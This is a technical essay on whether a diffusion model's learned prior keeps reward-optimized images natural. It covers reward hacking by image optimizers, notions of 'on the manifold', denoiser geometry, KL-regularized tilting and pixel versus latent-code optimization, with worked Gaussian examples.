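# Does a Diffusion Model's Learned Prior Keep Reward-Optimized Images Natural?

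## Diffusion models, rewards and what it means for an image to stay natural

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. One example is Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model that many researchers in this area use in experiments. During training, the network learns from captioned real images what pictures with a given caption tend to look like. The model's prior is the distribution of images it generates after this training, before any further adjustment.

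Developers usually express what people want from a picture separately, as a reward, which is a function that takes an image, often with its prompt, and returns a score. They then alter the random input, the sampling steps or the network's weights to raise the score. No reward captures picture quality completely, so an optimizer can raise the score in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The question is whether the prior prevents this by keeping the optimized images plausible.

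*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023) tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on prompts naming animals, using several rewards in separate runs. Two of these runs started from the same model, and so the same prior, but changed the images in different ways. When the reward was a predicted aesthetic rating, naturalistic images turned into artistic drawings. When the reward was higher for larger JPEG files, the images took on high-frequency noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses poorly.

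### From noise to image

Training begins by spoiling images. Take a clean image $x_0$, written as a long list of numbers, and mix it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

As $t$ increases from 0 to the final time $T$, the image's share $\alpha_t$ shrinks relative to the noise's share $\sigma_t$, until almost only noise remains. The noisy images at time $t$ have distribution $p_t$.

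The denoiser is a network that estimates the clean image $x_0$ from a noisy image $x_t$. Many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, $\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$. Partway through sampling, this average serves as a one-step guess of the final image, called the look-ahead estimate. It is blurry at high noise because it averages many different images.

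The denoiser also carries information about density. The score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, is the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest, and Tweedie's formula ties the two together:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2 \, \nabla \log p_t(x_t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

Given the clean image $x_0$, the noisy image $x_t$ follows a Gaussian centered at $\alpha_t x_0$, whose score is $(\alpha_t x_0 - x_t)/\sigma_t^2$. Averaging this score over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$ gives the score of $p_t$, and rearranging gives the formula. A network that denoises well therefore also estimates the direction toward denser regions of $p_t$.

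Sampling runs the noising backward, and there are two standard ways to do it. The deterministic way solves an ordinary differential equation from $t = T$ down to 0, and the stochastic way injects fresh noise as it goes:

$$dx = \left[f(t)\,x - \tfrac{1}{2} g^2(t)\, \nabla \log p_t(x)\right] dt,$$

$$dx = \left[f(t)\,x - g^2(t)\, \nabla \log p_t(x)\right] dt + g(t)\, d\bar{W}_t.$$

The noise schedule determines $f$ and $g$, and $\bar{W}_t$ is random motion running backward in time. With an exact score, the deterministic and stochastic samplers produce the same distribution of images. The initial noise alone determines the image in the deterministic sampler, but in the stochastic one the image also depends on the noise injected during sampling. Once all the random numbers $z$ are fixed, either sampler is a function $M(z)$ from noise to image.

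Flow-matching models differ slightly from diffusion models in that they learn a velocity that carries noise to data, then generate images by following it. For the usual Gaussian noising paths, *D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues, 2024) gives the ideal velocity as a weighted sum of the current point and the denoiser's estimate, so a flow-matching model also implicitly contains a denoiser.

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which runs diffusion on compressed codes of images. An encoder compresses a 512-by-512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to a code of 16,384, and a decoder turns the finished code back into pixels. Optimizing a reward can therefore change the pixels, the code, the noise, the intermediate denoising steps or the model's weights.

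### What the rewards measure

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) divides image rewards into those that a network has fitted to human judgments and those that follow a rule. ImageReward, HPS and PickScore are of the first kind. So is the aesthetic predictor in the animal experiments, a linear function of an image's CLIP embedding, fitted to 176,000 human ratings between 1 and 10. (CLIP is a network that maps images and texts into a shared vector space, so that a picture lands near its description.) The highest-rated images in that data are mostly artworks, as Black and colleagues note, which would explain the turn toward drawings.

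Rule-based rewards check one attribute. A text-recognition program (OCR) tests whether the requested words appear in the image, and an object detector tests whether the requested objects do. Researchers also use brightness and file size, which hardly anyone cares about for their own sake but which make failures easy to spot. He and colleagues point out that a fitted reward is accurate only near the images it was trained on, while a rule ignores everything except its own attribute. In their example, the prompt asks for a storefront with a word written on it, and the reward is OCR. Ordinary reinforcement learning increases the reward but produces a noisy, unrealistic picture with a blurry background.

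They also adopt a formal definition of when this can happen. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy that the optimizer works with, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the pretrained model. The proxy is hackable relative to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R] \quad \text{for some } \pi \text{ that maximizes } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde{R}].$$

This means that perfectly optimizing the proxy can leave the images worse than they were before optimization. However, nobody can compute $R$. The definition also implies that the noisy animals count as hacking only if somebody wanted a decent picture as well as a large file.

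### Four meanings of "on the manifold"

Choosing 786,432 pixel values at random produces static every time. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Under the manifold hypothesis, they also lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space. Moving an image along the surface, in a tangent direction, might turn a dog's head or change the light, while moving it off the surface, in a normal direction, might add grain that no camera produces.

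Papers on reward optimization often describe images as "on the manifold", but they use the phrase for at least four different properties: an image can be inside the model's support, inside its typical region, realistic to a person, or faithful to the prompt.

Support is the most common formal choice. It is, roughly, the set of images to which the model gives some positive density, and Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, define drift as a tuned model's leaving the support of the pretrained one. Taken literally, this test can never fail an image. Ben-Hamu and colleagues observe that, under mild assumptions, the deterministic sampler is a diffeomorphism of the whole space: a smooth map with a smooth inverse. For any target image $y$ whatsoever, including pure static, there is exactly one input noise $z$ that produces it. The density of the output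 is

$$p(y) = p_{\text{noise}}(z)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial y}\right|,$$

and both factors are positive, because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere and an invertible smooth map has a non-zero determinant. Nothing is outside the support. A latent model complicates this a little, since its decoder can reach only a thin subset of all pixel images, but among the codes the same argument applies. The surface in the hypothesis describes an idealized distribution of data. A trained sampler that stretches a Gaussian smoothly can squeeze nearly all its samples close to such a surface, and still the density off the surface never reaches zero.

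An image can be so improbable that nobody would sample it from the model in the lifetime of the universe. A better test is therefore whether the image lies in the typical region, where nearly all samples fall. The image's density is not a reliable way to check this.

Even in a Gaussian, the point of highest density can be far from a typical sample. In 16,384 dimensions, the size of a Stable Diffusion latent code, the density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the all-zero vector, about $e^{8192}$ times higher than at an ordinary draw. Yet a random draw will practically never land near zero, because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly every draw has a length within 3 of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses the same shell of radius $\sqrt{d}$ to explain how a region of high density can lie outside the region that contains almost all the probability.

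Images behave similarly. Ben-Hamu and colleagues took a 128-by-128-pixel test photograph from ImageNet, blanked out a square in the middle, and computed how likely each version was under a flow model trained on ImageNet. They measured this in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. The intact photograph scored 2.02 and the one with the hole scored 1.84. An image of this size has 49,152 values, so the difference of 0.18 adds up to roughly 8,800 bits, which means the model's density is about $2^{8800}$ times higher for the photograph with the hole.

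Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched systematically for the images with the highest density under a diffusion model. Their sampler follows the normal procedure down to a chosen noise level, then switches to the stochastic equation without its random term, which pushes the result toward high density. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its images had higher density than all 512 ordinary samples at every noise level they tried. On larger images, the results were blank when the switch came early, cartoon-like when it came at moderate noise, and blurry when it came late. The training data contained no cartoons. They also blurred photographs of faces to different degrees and found that blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across these images, the model's density estimates correlated at 97% with how little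 information each one held, as measured by its compressed file size. The model therefore tends to assign higher density to images with less detail, such as a gray square or a smooth blur.

So likelihood does not measure naturalness, and an optimizer that maximized it would produce featureless images. Likelihood can even rank whole datasets backward. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a flow model trained on CIFAR-10 has to flag photographs of house numbers as foreign. The model scores below 10%, where 50% is guessing, because it nearly always assigns a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on.

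Tests of typicality try to repair this. They compare the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of $N$ images with the entropy $H$ of the model's distribution, and accept the batch if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i) - H \right| \le \epsilon.$$

An image fails this kind of test if it is either too probable or too improbable. According to *LACToS* (2026), such tests detect foreign images better than likelihood does, especially in high dimensions. They are still crude because they reduce an image to one number. Someone could presumably add grain to a blurred photograph until its density fell back into the accepted range. The number also depends on the coordinates, so applying a brightness curve to every pixel changes which pictures have the highest density, even though it leaves the collection of pictures essentially intact.

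Researchers disagree about why likelihood fails. *The Signal in the Noise* mentions work that attributes the failure to errors in the trained models rather than to typicality, whereas *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* cites results in which the paradox persists even with a perfect density model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider generative models, including diffusion models, poorly suited to principled detection of out-of-distribution inputs. The typical region is probably the best account of what a prior covers, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether a particular image belongs to it.

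Realism to a person is a different property because it depends on what the viewer expects. A drawing of a dog can be a typical output of a model whose training data included drawings, and still disappoint someone who wanted a photograph. People also judge realism one picture at a time, so a model that returned the same flawless portrait on every run would satisfy any viewer who looked only once, even though it had lost nearly all of the prior's variety.

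A reward-optimized image can look natural and still not match its prompt. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) optimized the noise used to generate an image of a "black duck" for brightness, and after 50 steps the duck was white. White ducks exist and the model can generate them, so the image is plausible among the model's outputs as a whole, but it is very unlikely for that prompt.

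### Two ways to hack a reward

Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In one, the reward function has a shortcut, and the optimized images score highly while remaining barely distinguishable from samples of the pretrained model. In the other, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the optimized images leave the "support" of the pretrained distribution. Strictly, nothing leaves the support, so this is best read as meaning that the images leave the typical region, often the typical region for the given prompt. Their own explanation fits this reading. They trace the failure to noise vectors that would practically never be drawn at random, with the all-zero vector as the extreme case. The network makes large errors on these vectors because training never covered them.

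The prior can help with out-of-distribution hacking but not with shortcuts. A constraint that kept every image inside the typical region would rule out the noisy storefronts. It would not fix a reward that overvalues an ordinary feature, because the typical region already contains images with that feature, and the optimizer can find them. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that reward hacking in noise optimization arises from a shift in the output distribution. This is close to true by definition for out-of-distribution hacking, and it doesn't account for shortcuts.

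Some real cases are hard to classify. The white duck is out of distribution given the prompt, but it counts as a shortcut if one ignores the prompt. The animal drawings are even harder to classify, because the pretrained model could always produce drawings and the raters did like artworks. Whether the change is a hack depends on whether the person who typed "dog" would have minded getting a drawing.

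### Measuring how far the images have moved

Researchers cannot directly test whether an image lies in the typical region, so they use proxies, each of which is sensitive to only some of the four properties.

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two sets of images. It passes both through an image-recognition network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

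from their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. CMMD does a similar job with CLIP embeddings and a kernel-based distance that does not assume a Gaussian shape. Zhai and colleagues generated 900 reference images with Stable Diffusion v1.5, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts, and measured a CMMD of 0.281 for images from direct noise optimization against 0.063 for their own method, which penalizes departures in the distribution of images. The ordering is informative, and it agrees with what the pictures look like. But a distance between sets cannot say which image went wrong, and it rises just as readily when a reward changes the style in a way people like. CMMD has a further weakness when the reward is the aesthetic predictor. Reward and gauge both work from CLIP embeddings, so artifacts that barely register in CLIP can escape both.

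Many experiments score single images instead of measuring distances between populations of images. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025) reports rewards such as brightness and compressibility, and leaves population measures to future work. It also reports that optimizing hard for a reward sometimes produced completely white or single-colour images, which score very well on that reward.

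The CLIP score measures the similarity between an image's embedding and its prompt's embedding, and it mainly reflects how faithfully the image matches the prompt. Tang and colleagues use it to measure how far an image has strayed, which is reasonable when the expected failure is a duck of the wrong colour. It would also be the natural check on an example from Zhai and colleagues, in which noise optimization for the prompt "generate an image of a fly" produced an image that had a high aesthetic score but didn't contain a fly. It is a much weaker measure of realism, because an image can match its prompt and still be full of artifacts.

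Held-out reward models provide a broader check: one score is optimized while others that played no part in the optimization are tracked. Tang and colleagues do this with the aesthetic score, HPS and PickScore, optimizing each in turn. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) optimizes the aesthetic score and tracks the CLIP score and ImageReward, along with a separate measure of lost diversity. How much the check reveals depends on what the held-out model measures. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) optimizes GenEval, which uses an object detector to verify that the requested objects are present. The CLIP score also rose, which the paper takes as a sign that the gain was not reward hacking. PickScore fell late in the same runs, and the paper attributes this to GenEval favouring simple, unambiguous images. Both interpretations may be right, but the CLIP score alone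 would not have shown the decline in PickScore.

A deeper limit is that held-out models can share the target's errors, because they often come from similar data and networks. Han and colleagues add that drift is easy to notice under a reward like OCR, which measures only the text. It is harder to notice under PickScore, because that score depends on the quality of the whole image and the pictures keep looking good.

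Human comparison is the closest available stand-in for the true reward. Zhai and colleagues asked 100 people to choose between pairs of images optimized for the aesthetic score, and their method won about 80% of the comparisons against direct noise optimization even though its aesthetic scores were lower. That is strong evidence that the score is misleading. On the larger model SDXL, with HPS as the reward, the win rate was only 55.75%. A win rate is a relative measure, though, and both images in a pair may be poor. A single vote also mixes realism with faithfulness and taste. Han and colleagues reduced this mixing in a small study with 30 prompts by asking separate questions about text accuracy and visual quality. Zhai and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4o as a judge, but they told it to balance faithfulness, realism and the reward itself, so its verdicts depend partly on the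 reward being questioned. People comparing two images also can't tell whether a model has begun to give everyone the same image.

Researchers can measure the distance to the manifold itself only in toy problems. Han and colleagues defined a surface $z = f(x, y)$ in three dimensions, with two bumps as the preferred region, and trained a small flow model on it. They count a generated point as on the manifold if it lies within 0.15 of the surface vertically. This tolerance replaces the support used in their formal definition with a test that points can fail. After tuning with one setting of a standard preference method, 92% of 10,000 samples fell in the preferred region and 0% were on the surface. Judged only by a reward computed from $x$ and $y$, the tuning would have looked almost completely successful. However, the toy problem has no prompts or viewers, and it lacks the high-dimensional geometry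 in which a Gaussian's densest point is far from nearly all its samples.

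## How denoising pulls samples toward the training data, and its limits

Every sampling step moves the noisy image toward the denoiser's estimate of the clean one. If that estimate lies close to the training data, the sampler keeps pulling the image toward that data, even while a reward pushes it elsewhere. This pull is the main reason to expect reward-optimized images to stay natural.

### Denoising as projection

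To project a point onto a surface is to move it to the nearest point of that surface. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, explain why removing noise comes to nearly the same thing. Suppose clean images lie on a surface of $d$ dimensions in a space of $n$ pixel values, and add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to one of them, leaving out the factor $\alpha_t$ for now. The noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, but the part of it that runs along the surface has a length of only about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is much smaller than $n$, the noise is almost perpendicular to the surface, so the surface point nearest to the noisy image is almost the original image. With high probability,

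$$\|\mathrm{proj}(x_0+\sigma\varepsilon) - x_0\| \lesssim \sqrt{d/n}\;\,\mathrm{dist}(x_0+\sigma\varepsilon).$$

This requires $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ to be no larger than roughly the surface's reach, the distance within which every point near the surface has a single nearest point on it. A sphere's reach is its radius.

At high noise, the noisy image is so far from the training images that they all lie in about the same direction, and any weighted average of them approximates the nearest one well enough. Most models start sampling at a distance of 50 to 100 times the diameter of the training set. Between low and high noise there is no general guarantee, because a point midway between two training images has no single nearest one. Permenter and Yuan checked 10,000 sampling trajectories on CIFAR-10, using the ideal denoiser for that dataset, and found that the denoiser's error stayed small relative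 to the distance from the data.

If denoising is projection, sampling is a descent. One step of DDIM, a standard deterministic sampler, is

$$x_{t-1} = x_t - \left(1 - \frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\sigma_t}\right)\bigl(x_t - \hat{x}_0(x_t)\bigr).$$

When $\hat{x}_0$ is exactly the nearest data point, the last bracket is the gradient of half the squared distance to the data. The sampler then performs gradient descent on this quantity, and the distance shrinks in proportion to $\sigma_t$. Later steps therefore partly undo any push that moves the image off the surface.

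### What the denoiser lets through

How much of a push survives one pass through the denoiser depends on its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $\hat{x}_0$ with respect to $x_t$. Ben-Hamu and colleagues prove that this matrix is proportional to a covariance. The proof starts from Bayes' rule, which gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_0 \mid x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t x_0 - x_t}{\sigma_t^2} - \nabla\log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\bigl(x_0 - \hat{x}_0\bigr),$$

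where the second equality uses Tweedie's formula. Differentiating the average $\hat{x}_0 = \int x_0\, p(x_0 \mid x_t)\,dx_0$ then yields

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[x_0 (x_0 - \hat{x}_0)^\top \mid x_t\bigr] = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t).$$

The covariance is over all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. If those images differ in the tilt of a dog's head, a small push to $x_t$ that tilts the head changes the estimate, but a push that adds a kind of grain none of them has hardly changes it. Because a covariance matrix is symmetric, a reward's gradient is filtered in the same way when it is backpropagated through the denoiser. Differentiating through a whole sampler applies many such filters in sequence.

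Differentiating Tweedie's formula gives the denoiser's Jacobian as $(I + \sigma_t^2\nabla^2\log p_t)/\alpha_t$, so the score changes quickly in the directions the denoiser damps and slowly in those it passes. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) relies on this when it uses the pretrained model's Jacobian to weight prediction errors during tuning.

The denoiser's limit as the noise vanishes depends on what is assumed about the data. *Landing with the Score* (Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the data lie on a surface with no thickness. It proves that near the surface the denoiser tends to exact projection, with an error of at most a constant times $\sigma|\log\sigma|^3$, and that on the surface its Jacobian tends to the matrix that keeps tangent directions and removes normal ones. Ben-Hamu and colleagues assume a smooth density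 that fills the space, and prove that the denoiser tends to the identity, $\hat{x}_0 \approx x_t/\alpha_t$, so it removes no directions.

A Gaussian shows how both can be right. If clean images have variance $\lambda$ in some direction, the denoiser multiplies a push in that direction by

$$\frac{\alpha_t\lambda}{\alpha_t^2\lambda + \sigma_t^2}.$$

If the data have standard deviation 1 in a tangent direction and 0.05 in a normal direction, and the schedule satisfies $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, then at $\sigma_t = 0.5$ the denoiser keeps 87% of a tangent push and 0.9% of a normal one, which is close to projection. At $\sigma_t = 0.01$, well below the thickness of the data, it keeps 96% of the normal push. At low enough noise, a trained model probably also keeps most of a normal push, because its distribution has some thickness everywhere.

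### Which surface the network learns

Because the training set is finite, a denoiser that fitted its training objective perfectly would send almost every sample to a training image. Real models generate new images, so the surface their samples are pulled toward must contain more than the training set. In *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) attribute this ability to generate new images to smoothing. They suppose that a network learns a blurred version of the perfect score, and they model the blurring by averaging the score over nearby points.

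The score is the gradient of the log-density, so blurring the score also blurs the log-density. This keeps places away from the data improbable, because the log-density values averaged there are hugely negative. Blurring the density itself, as kernel density estimation does, spreads probability off the surface where the data lie.

For a flat surface, the result is exact. The log-density of the noised training set is the sum of a term that depends on position along the surface and a penalty on distance from it, $-\mathrm{dist}(x)^2/2\sigma^2$, that is the same for every training image. Averaging over random shifts of $x$ adds only a constant to the penalty, so smoothing changes the shape of the log-density only along the surface. For curved surfaces, Farghly and colleagues prove an approximate version, which holds when the blur across the surface is small compared with the reach.

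The paper also tests this on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, each encoded as 32 numbers. Blurring the score more turned samples into new but legible 4s, whereas blurring the density soon ruined the digit. These experiments blur the score by formula, so they don't show how closely a trained network resembles the blurred-score model.

Too much smoothing distorts the surface. When the training points lay on a wavy circle, light smoothing kept the waves, heavier smoothing produced a plain circle, and still heavier smoothing collapsed the samples to the centre. Farghly and colleagues conclude that many surfaces can fit the same finite data and that the biases of training determine which one the model learns. The sampler pulls images toward the network's own interpolation of the data, and an image there can still look wrong to a person.

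The pull toward the surface seems to be easier to learn than the distribution along it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, expand the log-density at low noise:

$$\log p_\sigma(x) = -\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log p_{\mathrm{data}}(\text{nearest point}) + \dots$$

with further terms for dimension and curvature. The distance term grows as $1/\sigma^2$ while the data's density stays in a term of fixed size. They prove that samples still concentrate on the surface when the score error is large, provided it grows more slowly than $1/\sigma^2$. Reproducing the right distribution along the surface requires an error that vanishes. In their test with a network trained on points from an ellipse, the samples' distribution differed substantially from that of the data. A model could therefore be reliable about what a photograph looks like and quite wrong about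 how common each kind is.

*Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (2026) reports a compatible result for flat surfaces, where the part of the score perpendicular to the surface can generalize even when the model has nearly memorized its training images. But both the score and its error are largest in those perpendicular directions.

Evidence from a large image model is weaker. In *TCFG*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 17,000 scores from Stable Diffusion v1.5 at each noise level and found that a few directions dominated at every level. They interpret these as the normal directions of a surface. That interpretation fits the result only loosely, because a low-dimensional surface in 16,384 dimensions should have thousands of normal directions, not a few.

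### Where the pull gives out

The denoiser damps normal pushes but doesn't block them, so a steep enough reward can overcome the damping. In the Gaussian example at $\sigma_t = 0.5$, a tangent push moves the estimate about 100 times as far as an equal normal push. A reward 100 times steeper in the normal direction would therefore move the estimate about equally far in both directions, but that distance is 20 times as many standard deviations in the normal direction. A neural network reward could plausibly be that steep. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) cites earlier findings that adversarial perturbations, tiny changes chosen to alter a network's output, push images off the data manifold.

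The damping also depends on the denoiser being accurate, and training makes it accurate only on noisy versions of real images. At each noise level, these noisy images concentrate on a shell around a scaled copy of the data surface, at a distance of about $\sigma_t\sqrt{n-d}$. *HARPOON* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating tables, describes how a push can move a sample off its shell, to inputs for which the model's estimates are unreliable. Even a push straight toward the clean data can do this, because the sample then has less noise than the denoiser was trained to handle at that step. Permenter and Yuan's guarantee likewise applies only while $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ matches the true distance to the data within a fixed factor.

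A score error can be harmless on the training distribution but harmful elsewhere. For example, an error that rotates points around the centre of a round Gaussian cloud has no effect on the cloud as a whole, because the cloud looks the same after any rotation. But if the cloud is shifted to one side, the same rotation around the original centre carries it away from its new position.

*Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (Luo, Yao and Li, 2026) develops this idea for classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making images follow their captions more closely. Guidance combines the model's scores with and without the caption, $s^c$ and $s^u$, into $\gamma s^c + (1-\gamma)s^u$, and $\gamma > 1$ exaggerates the caption's influence. The paper splits each score error into a part that changes the density of the samples and a part that moves samples around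 without changing it. Stronger guidance gives the samples a different density, which the second part does change. For a class of Gaussian mixtures, the paper proves that these newly active errors account for most of the damage when guidance is strong enough.

They also cite a one-dimensional construction in which both scores have arbitrarily small training error, yet strong guidance still sends samples outside the data's support with high probability. Their only evidence on real images is visual comparisons on CIFAR-10, and their theory covers guidance by captions, not rewards. But a reward also moves samples into regions where the scores' error was never measured in training, so there is little reason to expect rewards to be safer than captions.

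Timing matters too, because sampling has finitely many steps and a late push has few of them left to correct it. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, solve the deterministic sampler exactly for Gaussian data. A push made at noise level $\sigma_t$, in a direction with variance $\lambda$, reaches the final image multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_t^2 + \lambda\alpha_t^2}}.$$

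If the variance is zero, the push vanishes completely no matter how late it comes, but with a standard deviation of 0.05, some of it remains. For the stochastic sampler, the average effect is the denoiser factor given earlier. This is because an exact stochastic sampler started from $x_t$ draws from the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, and $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of those images.

| Noise level $\sigma_t$ at the push | Normal push surviving, stochastic sampler | Normal push surviving, deterministic sampler |
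|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 98% |

In this example, the deterministic sampler does not shrink a push when it is measured in standard deviations. The noisy distribution has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \lambda\alpha_t^2}$ in the pushed direction and the final one has $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so a push of two standard deviations at its own noise level is still two standard deviations at the end. An early push does little damage only because the same absolute distance is fewer standard deviations at high noise.

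These figures are illustrative. Wang and Vastola found that the Gaussian solution predicts pretrained models well early in sampling. But most of the push normal to the manifold that is left uncorrected comes late in sampling. Real samplers also make numerical errors because they take finite steps, and according to *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), these errors accumulate and can carry samples off the manifold.

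### The best possible trade between reward and prior

All these limits concern imperfect networks or interrupted sampling. Suppose instead that an optimizer could find the ideal compromise between a reward $r$ and the prior $p$. The usual way to define it is to choose the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

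The KL penalty grows as $\pi$ departs from the prior, and $\beta$ sets its price. Define the reward-tilted distribution

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$, assumed finite, makes the total probability 1. Substituting $\log p(x) = \log p^*(x) - r(x)/\beta + \log Z$ into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the optimum is $\pi = p^*$, the prior multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

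This can be worked out by hand for the two-direction Gaussian. Let the prior have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1,\ 0.0025)$, and let the reward be linear with gradient $g = (1, 20)$, so that it is 20 times steeper off the manifold than along it. Completing the square in the exponent,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \tfrac{1}{\beta}g^\top x = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma g\right)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(x - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma g\right) + \text{constant}.$$

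The optimum is a Gaussian with the prior's covariance and a mean shifted by $\Sigma g/\beta$. The covariance shrinks the gradient's off-manifold component, much as it does inside the denoiser, so $\Sigma g = (1, 0.05)$ points almost entirely along the manifold.

At $\beta = 0.5$ the mean moves to $(2, 0.1)$, which is 2 standard deviations in each direction. About 2% of the prior's samples lie at least that far out, so the new mean is unusual but still plausible under the prior. At $\beta = 0.1$ it moves to $(10, 0.5)$, or 10 standard deviations in each direction, where samples from the prior practically never fall. The KL divergence, which equals $1/\beta^2$ in this example, rises from 4 to 100. So even the exact optimum leaves the typical region when the reward rises steeply away from the manifold and the penalty is weak.

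The shift in any direction, measured in standard deviations, equals the standard deviation in that direction times the reward's slope, divided by $\beta$. With a slope of 1 in the normal direction instead of 20, the normal shift at $\beta = 0.1$ would be only half a standard deviation. The tangent shift would still be 10, which may produce an extreme version of an ordinary feature rather than grain. Small shifts also add up across many normal directions. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each of 10,000 independent directions amounts to 10 standard deviations overall. A linear reward exaggerates the effect because it rises without limit, while most real scores eventually level off.

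If the data had no thickness, the normal shift would be zero at every $\beta$. A pretrained model's distribution does have thickness, and Kharitenko and colleagues warn that when $\beta$ is too small, the exponential factor dominates and drives samples far from the data. They propose optimizing over the surface directly. Their method filters the objective's gradient through the denoiser's Jacobian, takes a step, and denoises the result to return to the surface. They tested it on orthogonal matrices and on simulated control of a pendulum and a car, but not on images. The proofs require a denoiser that is accurate everywhere near the surface, which training does not guarantee. In one of the control tasks, the iterates strayed from the surface, and the objective being optimized differed significantly from its true value before the method recovered.

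## Optimizing pixels compared with optimizing a compressed code

An optimizer can raise an image's reward by changing the pixels themselves, or by changing other numbers from which a network produces the pixels. Write the image as $x = G(u)$, where $u$ holds the numbers that the optimizer changes and $G$ turns them into pixels. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $u$ by $\eta J^\top \nabla r(x)$, where $J = \partial G/\partial u$ is the Jacobian of $G$. To first order, the image then moves by

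$$\Delta x \approx J\,\Delta u = \eta\, J J^\top \nabla r(x).$$

*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken et al., 2024) derives this rule to compare the two approaches. For raw pixels, $J$ is the identity, so the image moves directly along the reward's gradient. For a compressed code, $J$ is the Jacobian of the decoder, and for input noise it is the Jacobian of the whole sampler.

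The singular value decomposition $J = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives $JJ^\top = U\Sigma^2U^\top$. Each column of $U$ is a direction in image space, and the rule multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by the square of $G$'s sensitivity there. One factor of the sensitivity comes from mapping the gradient back to $u$, and the other comes from mapping the step forward to the image. If $G$ cannot move the image in some direction, the gradient's component in that direction becomes zero.

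In the two-direction Gaussian, the reward's gradient is $g = (1, 20)$. A sampler for this prior scales standard noise by the two standard deviations, so $J = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.05)$ and $JJ^\top = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.0025)$. A pixel step moves the image along $g$, almost directly off the surface, while a noise step moves it along $JJ^\top g = (1, 0.05)$, which is nearly parallel to the surface.

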